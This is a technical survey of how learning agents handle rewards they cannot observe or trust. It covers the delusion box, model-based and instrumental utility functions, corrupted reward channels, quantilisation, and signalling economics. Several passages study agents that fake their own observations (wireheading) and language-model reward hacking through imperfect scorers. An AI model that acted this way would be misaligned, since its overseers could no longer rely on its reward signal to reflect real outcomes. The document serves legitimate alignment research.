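The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the amount. If reaching the real goal takes ten steps and the box can fake the evidence in three, the agent will use the box even if it assigns only a 1/128 probability to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for every correct prediction, so it programs the box to produce something easy to predict, such as the same observation forever.

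Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent that already knows the true environment wouldn't keep using the box, because the box would only hide the inner environment from it. They expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent has such a box in the original house, where the visitors bring visible rewards of +1 and −1. It programs the box to always report the highest reward, so it no longer matters which visitor it follows, though it could still observe the difference between them. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations as well, so they may no longer see the visitors at all. A knowledge-seeking agent would still find out which visitor was which, but in the house with the hidden account, even this agent cannot learn anything about the deposits.

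Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's own program. In a simple case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a box has the same best policy as an agent that cares only about keeping its program intact. If one visitor might delete the program, the reinforcement-learning agent again has a reason to tell the visitors apart, but it still has no reason to care about the account.

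*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) compares the delusion box to an experiment in which rats neglected eating to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. It proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the environment instead of from its observations. If the model includes the box, faking an observation doesn't improve anything the agent values. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that errors in the model then become errors in the utility function, and recommends that the agent keep updating both as its history grows. Updating doesn't help with the hidden account, because a model that swaps the two visitors fits every possible history as well as the correct model does.

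*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a similar gap between a person's judgement and the agent's reward. A principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state $s$ and gives an inner reward $u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is a utility function that the agent doesn't know. The agent receives $d_s(u^*(s))$, where the function $d_s$ may distort the inner reward. If $d_s$ returns the same number for every inner reward, the received reward contains no evidence about $u^*$. This is an extreme case of the corrupted reward channel that Everitt and colleagues study.

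### A utility function over programs

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, proposes a goal that can refer to things the agent never sees. The environment's program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so Mennen makes utility a function of these two. In AIXI's choice rule, $u(q, a_{1:m})$ takes the place of the sum of rewards:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} u(q, a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

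Unlike AIXI, Mennen's agent can value two programs differently even if they always print the same percepts, because one may compute a growing account and the other a shrinking one. The agent also has no incentive to fake its percepts, provided $u$ correctly evaluates what happens in each program.

Suppose the agent considers one program for $\nu_R$ and one for $\nu_B$, and the program for $\nu_R$ is one bit shorter. The odds are 2 to 1 that red makes the deposits. If utility is the change in the balance, following red is worth

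$$\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times (-1) = \tfrac13$$

of a dollar a day. Following blue is worth −1/3 and staying in the hallway 0, so the agent follows red. After a thousand days the odds are still 2 to 1. If it's wrong, the account has lost a thousand dollars, and the agent still expects to gain a third of a dollar tomorrow. With a reference machine on which the program for $\nu_B$ was one bit shorter, it would have followed blue just as persistently.

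So this agent cares which visitor is which, but its belief about that comes from its prior. Unlike AIXI, it would also pay to find out. Knowing the truth would raise its expected gain from a third of a dollar a day to a full dollar, so with 30 days left it would pay up to $20 for one look at a bank statement.

We could get the same behaviour from a utility function over histories by giving each day spent following red a value of 1/3 and each day spent following blue −1/3. Each value is the average utility over the two programs, weighted by the probability the agent gives each program. In general, the average has to cover every program that fits the history, which no computer can calculate exactly. The prior also becomes part of the goal, since a different prior would require different numbers.

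Writing down $u$ is very hard. The designer has to specify how to find the bank account in any program, and the parts of a program aren't labeled. Some programs may not contain an account at all. A program gets more weight for being short and for predicting percepts, and the account never affects a percept. If simulating the account takes 20 extra bits, a program that includes it has about a millionth of the weight of one that leaves it out.

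Suppose $u$ is 0 for every program without an account. Following red is then worth about a third of a millionth of a dollar a day, which is still enough to decide between the hats if nothing else distinguishes them. But if the agent also values a warm kitchen, even slightly, it will probably choose the kitchen.

The true world may also be too complex to be among the candidates. The programs that gain weight are then approximations that predict the percepts well but aren't guaranteed to describe correctly what produces them.

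There's a more technical problem if the agent lives forever. Suppose it gets a utility of $1-1/n$ if it first follows a visitor on day $n$, and 0 if it never does. It could always get more by waiting another day, so it waits forever and gets 0. Mennen avoids this by requiring utility to be continuous, which ensures that a best policy exists. Continuity means that two action sequences have nearly the same utility if they first differ only in the distant future.

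### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asks when an agent can learn to pursue a reward that it doesn't perceive. Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to protect people in Africa from malaria. Alice may never see the result, but someone could go and check.

Kosoy begins with a case in which nobody could check which action is better. The agent has two actions and always receives the same observation. One action leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The first step always has a reward of 1/2. This is essentially the hidden account, and none of the agent's actions is irreversible.

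With even odds, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step whatever the agent does. An agent that knew the right action would get 1 at every step after the first. For a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted totals are

$$\tfrac12\times\frac{1}{1-0.9} = 5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12+\frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 9.5$$

The difference of 4.5 is the agent's regret, meaning its expected loss compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. If we replaced the hidden reward with its expected value of 1/2, the agent would behave the same but its regret would appear to be 0. Kosoy therefore measures regret using the hidden reward itself.

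Kosoy's solution is to restrict what the reward can depend on. An *instrumental state* consists of the probabilities of all future observations for every way of acting. If two situations would look the same under every experiment, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. An instrumental reward function $R$ also has to be continuous and to respect mixtures:

$$R\big(p\,\theta + (1-p)\,\theta'\big) = p\,R(\theta) + (1-p)\,R(\theta')$$

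Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are instrumental states, and $p$ is a probability. The condition is there because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery between them.

Kosoy proves that every instrumental reward function corresponds to an experiment (a policy that is certain to stop eventually) and a bounded score $r(h)$ for the history $h$ it produces. The expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every such experiment and score define an instrumental reward function.

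Observing something may destroy it. In one of Kosoy's examples, a paperclip-making agent uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. Opening a shutter to look inside ruins the metal, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time.

In the visitors example, we could replace the account with a new piggy bank each day. The learner can break one open to count the coins, but the money in it is then lost. If each visitor always does the same thing, the learner can follow red one day and blue another, breaking the piggy bank each time to find out what that visitor does. It can then follow the better visitor for years without seeing another coin. It cares about money it never observes, and it knows what the visitors do because it once checked. The original account can't be checked this way, so an instrumental reward function can't depend on the money in it.

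Kosoy's main theorem bounds the regret in a setting with finitely many states and actions. The agent sees the current state but may not know what that state is worth. Kosoy's example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It sees which metal each ball is made of but has to experiment to find out which metal is heavier. Red and blue hats pose the same problem if the learner can test what their wearers do.

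For some constant $C$, there are policies whose regret, as an average loss per step, satisfies

$$\limsup_{\gamma\to1}\frac{\text{regret}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\text{est}})(D_{MB}+1)(D_{RVO}+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}}\le C$$

The quantity $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest expected time an experiment can take. The quantity $\tau$ measures how much reward the agent can lose by starting in a bad position. It has to be finite, which rules out traps. The two dimensions $D_{MB}$ and $D_{RVO}$ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. If all four are finite, the regret shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

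The policies use a form of Thompson sampling and run experiments between periods of ordinary action. When the agent perceives its rewards directly, the corresponding bound has a square root instead of a cube root. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 divides the cube-root expression by about 3.7 and the square-root one by about 7, so learning about unseen rewards is slower.

Some reasonable goals don't fit this framework. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body, and that will never observe whether this worked. If the formalism represents death by a single blank observation that repeats forever, every death is the same instrumental state, and a successful sacrifice has the same reward as a pointless one. Kosoy notes that the robot could value the two differently if we gave up the guarantee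 of learning and chose the best policy under its prior. Mennen's agent chooses its policy this way.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Any utility function for AIXI also has to deal with programs that stop producing output, which no general method can identify in advance. Because of these programs, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept might add up to only 0.9. With ordinary rewards, AIXI can count the rewards received before a program stops. But a utility function over infinite histories is undefined for a history that breaks off.

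In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's probability of dying. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Death is therefore the worst outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, but it becomes the best if we subtract 1 from every other reward. An agent that knows its environment seeks certain death when all other rewards are negative. In an environment that never stops, shifting the rewards this way makes no difference to the agent's behaviour.

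They also prove that the longer AIXI survives, the less likely it considers death on its actual path, however dangerous the environment really is. It may still give death a high probability after actions it never takes, so a learner that always follows red could go on believing that following blue would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI maximise any continuous utility function of its history. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops may just have failed to make a prediction. On this view, the missing 0.1 represents ignorance, and AIXI's beliefs correspond to a credal set, which contains every probability distribution $p$ that gives each event at least as much probability as the incomplete distribution $\nu$ does.

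This approach comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which allows beliefs that don't determine a single number for every event. To make decisions, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility in the credal set:

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)} \int u\,dp$$

Here $\text{Core}(\nu)$ is the credal set. Suppose the learner assigns probability 0.5 to a good outcome with utility 1 and probability 0.4 to a bad outcome with utility −1. If the missing 0.1 is treated as death with utility 0, the expected utility is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The Choquet integral instead assigns the missing 0.1 to the bad outcome, which gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

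When no reward is negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the two approaches give the same values, because the worst continuation of any history is a reward of 0 forever. They can lead to different choices if 0 is not a possible reward. In an example from the paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time it is chosen, there is a 1/2 chance that the sequence ends before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the sequence means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If the end means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step, which raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice.

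The Choquet integral also has a computational advantage. If a procedure can approximate both the utility function and the probabilities from below, then a procedure can also approximate the resulting value from below. This guarantee can fail if the end of a sequence means death and some rewards are negative. The result also doesn't directly improve on what researchers already knew about approximating AIXI.

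Wyeth and Hutter don't think ignorance alone justifies pessimism. One alternative, which goes back to Solomonoff, is to rescale the probabilities, as in the partial repair of joint AIXI. In a comment on the paper *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth adds that writing down a utility function that is both safe and useful probably isn't easy.

A pessimistic learner might avoid the blue hat because more of its programs stop after "follow blue" than after "follow red", which has nothing to do with who is making the deposits. The programs for $\nu_R$ and $\nu_B$ can both go on predicting forever, so there's no missing probability to represent the learner's ignorance about the account. The learner still has exact odds of 2 to 1 on red, because the two programs differ in length by one bit.

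## How should an agent treat agents it cannot tell apart?

The learner with odds of 2 to 1 on the red hat could at least see the hats. If nothing in its history distinguishes two visitors, it has to treat them alike. A policy $\pi$ chooses actions from the history $h$ and nothing else. Suppose a visitor is at the door and $h$ contains no clue to whether it is the good one. The probability of any action $a$ is then the same in both cases:

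$$P(a \mid h, \text{good}) = \pi(a \mid h) = P(a \mid h, \text{bad})$$

So a learner that follows the good visitor 90% of the time also follows the bad one 90% of the time. It can choose at random which visitors to follow, but on average those will be no better than the ones it doesn't follow.

The learner treats the visitors alike from lack of information rather than fairness. As soon as it can see a difference between them, even an irrelevant one, it can treat them differently. If the visitors pick their hats at random every morning, colour has nothing to do with character, but the learner can still follow every red hat and avoid every blue one, and it may do so forever if it has a dogmatic prior against blue hats.

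### Three rules for one example

Let the good visitor bring a gain of 1 and the bad one a loss of 3, while staying in the hallway brings 0. The learner meets a stranger that it won't recognise again, and a share $p$ of such strangers are good. The expected reward for following is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 3 = 4p - 3$$

A learner that maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, follows only if $p$ is above 3/4. Over many meetings, no other rule earns more on average if $p$ is correct. If the learner could recognise the visitor later, a trial might be worthwhile at a much lower $p$, as in the earlier calculation for patient learners. The main objection to the rule is that $p$ may be wrong. In the reshuffled house, where the learner sees its rewards, experience corrects $p$ as long as the learner keeps following visitors. If the difference is hidden, $p$ stays at its prior value, so two learners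 that start with 0.76 and 0.74 will behave in opposite ways forever.

A worst-case rule doesn't need $p$. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) applies one to problems in which the agent can never observe some of its rewards. The method sets each of those rewards to its lowest possible value and looks for the best policy under that assumption. In the paper's example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It never finds out what is on the left, so it takes the gold. By the same rule, our learner avoids both visitors if it can't observe what they do.

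This gives the learner a guarantee that holds whichever visitor it meets. But if the treasure was on the left, the learner never gets it. The rule also treats a one-in-a-million chance of a snake the same as a certainty. Wyeth and Hutter, whose Choquet integral is also a worst-case rule, doubted that ignorance alone justifies such pessimism.

A pessimistic agent may also give up on rewards that it could have observed with more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two modes. In one, the agent explores, with a bonus for trying to observe rewards it has rarely or never seen. In the other, it assumes the worst about any reward it still hasn't seen. An agent with only the first mode could keep trying forever to observe rewards that can't be observed. The combined method learned faster than an earlier algorithm in more than four dozen test problems. With this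 method, our learner would follow each visitor several times before concluding that it can't see their effects.

A third rule, minimax regret, limits how much the learner loses compared with someone who knows whether the visitor is good or bad. If the learner follows with probability $x$, its expected regret is $1-x$ with the good visitor and $3x$ with the bad one. The larger of the two is smallest at $x = 1/4$, where both equal 3/4. This rule doesn't need $p$ either, and unlike the worst-case rule it counts a missed gain as a loss. But it ignores any evidence about $p$, so the learner would follow a quarter of all visitors even if it knew that 99% of them were bad.

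These are the average rewards per meeting under each rule, if the expected-value learner knows $p$:

| Share of good visitors | Expected value | Worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0 | 0.24 |

### What is a test or a mark worth?

The learner may be able to pay for a test that identifies the visitor before it decides. With a perfect test it follows only good visitors and earns $p$ per meeting on average. Without the test, it earns the larger of 0 and $4p-3$. The test is therefore worth

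$$p - \max(0,\,4p-3) = \min\big(p,\;3(1-p)\big)$$

The test is worth the most, 0.75, at $p = 3/4$, where the learner would otherwise be undecided. At $p = 0.99$ it is worth only 0.03.

A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.45 at $p = 3/4$ but nothing at $p = 0.95$. At $p = 0.95$, the learner would follow the visitor even after a bad result, because the visitor would still be good with probability 0.83.

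The result of a test is useful for longer if the learner can also mark the visitor, for instance with a splash of paint. Take the reshuffled house again, where exactly one of two visitors is good and the learner can follow either. Without a test or a mark, it stays in the hallway and earns 0. With a lasting mark on one visitor, it can follow either of them once, at an average cost of 1, and it then knows whom to follow at every later step. The discounted total is

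$$-1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The learner earns 1 with a single test and no mark, because the next shuffle makes the result useless. With both a test and a mark, it follows the good visitor from the start.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | One test | Lasting mark | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 100 |

A patient learner gains far more from the mark than from the test. Rewards here are noiseless, so one meeting reveals what the test would, but the learner has no substitute for the mark.

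*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example of a test that an agent should use while learning and then stop using. The agent walks along a row of cells with a reward at the right-hand end, but it sees this reward only if it has pressed a button that turns on monitoring, which incurs a penalty at every step. The agent has to press the button to learn the best policy, which is to walk to the end with the monitor off and collect the reward without seeing it.

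### When the evidence itself may be wrong

Everitt and colleagues' model of corrupted reward drops the earlier assumption that the learner can trust the rewards it sees. In the pairs described earlier, two environments give the same readings but have opposite true rewards. The agent behaves the same in both, so its total true rewards over $t$ steps in the two environments add up to $t$, and any increase in one total lowers the other by the same amount.

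Everitt and colleagues derive a no-free-lunch theorem from this. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of environments that allows every true reward function and every fault. For any policy $\pi$, the worst-case regret satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi'} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi')$$

The best possible policy can therefore do no more than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

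In a much easier version of the problem, at most $q$ states have corrupt readings, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards. Two kinds of Bayesian agent still do badly. One maximises the observed reward and may settle in a corrupt state, such as the robot's shower. The other treats readings only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. It can't learn which states are corrupt, so it settles where it expects the highest true reward, which may also be a corrupt state. With 100 states at risk, both agents can lose 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 per step.

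Evidence from other states can help an agent learn a state's true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the sensor is faulty. If it could ask someone in the kitchen, it could check the reading. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from one state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of states that give false reports. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, if at most two rooms in the house give false reports about a visitor, reports from five rooms are enough. Under either condition, the average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward shrinks to zero.

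In practice, such evidence could come from stories about what people value or from careful human evaluations. Watching an expert act is less reliable because the expert's choices mostly reveal the value of nearby states, and the agent may misperceive those choices exactly where it needs them.

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models use this kind of evidence. In its game, one of two buttons pays a point, and after four rounds the reported payouts may flip. A flip means either that the buttons have swapped or that the scorekeeper has started lying, and the reports look the same either way. Nik Khah then added one verified result, which shows whether the scorekeeper is lying. The two largest models detected a lying scorekeeper at least 99.6% of the time. But one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time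 when nothing had changed. It made no such errors when the prompt stated the answer, so it had understood the question. A learner with the same bias would avoid many good visitors even after receiving proof that they were good. The models tested were older and had to reply with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer ones may well do better.

### Choosing at random

Everitt and colleagues' other remedy, quantilisation, is an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor and needs no extra evidence. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one of them at random and stays there.

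Suppose there are $N$ states, and high readings are common enough that at least $(1-\delta)N$ states are on the list. At worst, $q$ of these are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, while the others have at least $\delta$. The expected true reward per step is then at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right)$$

The best choice is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/N}$, which limits the average regret to

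$$1 - \left(1-\sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent should set $\delta$ to about 0.97, and it loses at most 0.06 per step.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with $\delta = 0.8$ averaged 0.77. With only one goal tile, it averaged 0.05, so the method depends on plenty of good alternatives.

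Randomising works here because an agent that looks for the highest reading tends to choose states where the reading is too high. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomising would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were in random places. If two visitors give the same readings, looking for high readings doesn't lead the learner to the bad one, so randomising can help only if something else connects the learner's choice with the bad visitor.

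Imagine ten identical visitors, one of them bad, and a learner that always follows the one in front. If their order is random, the learner earns

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$$

per meeting, and it would earn the same by picking a visitor at random. But if the bad visitor has noticed this habit and pushes to the front, the habit costs the learner 3 every time, while a random choice still earns 0.6 on average.

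This also changes what a worst-case learner should do. If it is sure that only one of the ten visitors is bad, it should follow one at random, because its expected reward is 0.6 no matter which visitor is bad. If there are two visitors and one is bad, a random choice has an expected reward of −1, so the learner should still avoid both.

In Λ, the learner gains nothing by randomising before it can tell from its rewards which agent is which. The starting cells are random, so Evil is no more likely than Good to end up in the position the learner prefers.

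A learner may also find it hard to give visitors it can't tell apart an equal chance of being chosen. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilising agent picks between the two states at random and reaches the good one half the time. Similarly, if the same bad visitor is behind nine of ten doors, the learner should choose at random between visitors rather than doors, but it may not realise that those nine doors lead to the same visitor.

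Later work has mostly studied cases where bad options look different. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that corrupt rewards differ sharply from those of nearby states, but look-alike agents produce no such spike. In two toy environments, its agent learned the best policy without seeing the true rewards, using about twice as much data as an agent that saw them.

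More recent papers study language models that write $n$ answers and choose the one that an imperfect scoring model rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that quality can improve as selection becomes stricter and then get worse past a threshold, and recommends staying closer to the model's ordinary answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism instead, and proves that this improves on taking the top score in a simplified setting. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds noise to the selection. If scoring errors follow a normal distribution, taking the top score overrates the chosen answer by an amount that grows without limit as $n$ increases, but adding the noise keeps that amount bounded. In all three papers, the harm comes from selecting for scoring errors, which cannot happen between two look-alikes with equal scores.

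### Visitors who can leave

So far the share of good visitors has been fixed, but it may depend on how the learner treats visitors. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed this problem for used cars. Sellers know whether their car is good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then prefer to keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and therefore the price.

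The same can happen in the house. Suppose 90 good visitors and 10 bad ones come by, and the learner pays each a fee equal to the average gain from following a visitor. The bad visitors come for any fee. The good ones have other things they could do, so thirty come only for a fee of at least 0.7, thirty for at least 0.5 and thirty for at least 0.2.

| Good visitors | Bad visitors | Average gain, paid as a fee | Who leaves |
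|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.60 | those who need 0.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.43 | those who need 0.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | those who need 0.2 |
| 0 | 10 | −3 | |

A learner that planned ahead would foresee the departures but couldn't profitably prevent them. A fee of 0.7 would keep every visitor, but the average visitor is worth only 0.6 to the learner, and lower fees fail in the same way. Yet each good visitor is worth 1 to the learner, which is more than any of them asks.

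In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price $P$ of up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below $P$ will sell. The average car on offer then has quality $P/2$ and is worth $3P/4$ to a buyer, which is less than the price. At prices above 2, the average car is still worth less to a buyer than the price, so no car is sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

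One option is to inspect the goods. Akerlof describes shoppers in India who had to pick through their rice because somebody had added stones of the same colour and shape. This is a test in the sense above, and it takes the shopper time.

### Signals that bad agents can't afford

Good agents may also spend resources to set themselves apart. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considers an employer who can't observe how productive applicants are. Half would produce 1 and half would produce 2, so the employer pays everyone 1.5. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model, but a level $y$ of it costs the more productive applicants $y/2$ and the others $y$.

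If the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else, the less productive get no education when $2-y^*<1$, and the more productive get $y^*$ when $2-y^*/2>1$. Both conditions hold for any $y^*$ between 1 and 2, so the employer can tell the two groups apart, and experience confirms its beliefs.

The separation may not benefit anyone. At $y^*=1.5$, a productive worker keeps 1.25 after paying for education and a less productive one gets 1, while both got 1.5 when the employer treated them alike. If only 20% of applicants are productive, the common wage is 1.2 and productive workers gain slightly by signalling. Spence also found stable outcomes in which nobody signals, and others in which everybody acquires the same education and the employer learns nothing from it.

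*Signaling to Experts* uses a stricter definition of a stable outcome. Under it, if firms have no information of their own, only the lowest level of signalling that separates the groups is stable. If firms have tests that sometimes pass the wrong workers, signalling becomes partial. Akerlof and Spence shared the 2001 economics prize with Joseph Stiglitz, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) wrote that the research behind it had transformed how economists think about markets.

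Spence's model also shows how an irrelevant mark can sustain unequal treatment. Men and women in his example are equally productive and have the same education costs, but an employer that sees an applicant's sex can require an education level of 1.1 from men and 1.9 from women. After education costs, a productive man keeps 1.45 and a productive woman 1.05. Everyone who reaches the required level is productive, so nothing the employer observes contradicts its beliefs. The employer could set different requirements by hat colour in the same way.

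All of this requires agents that care how others treat them. Good and Evil gain nothing from being followed and can't leave the environment, so the learner can't drive Good away by treating both as average. Good also can't use a signal to distinguish itself, because Evil runs the same program and would send the same signal in the same situation.
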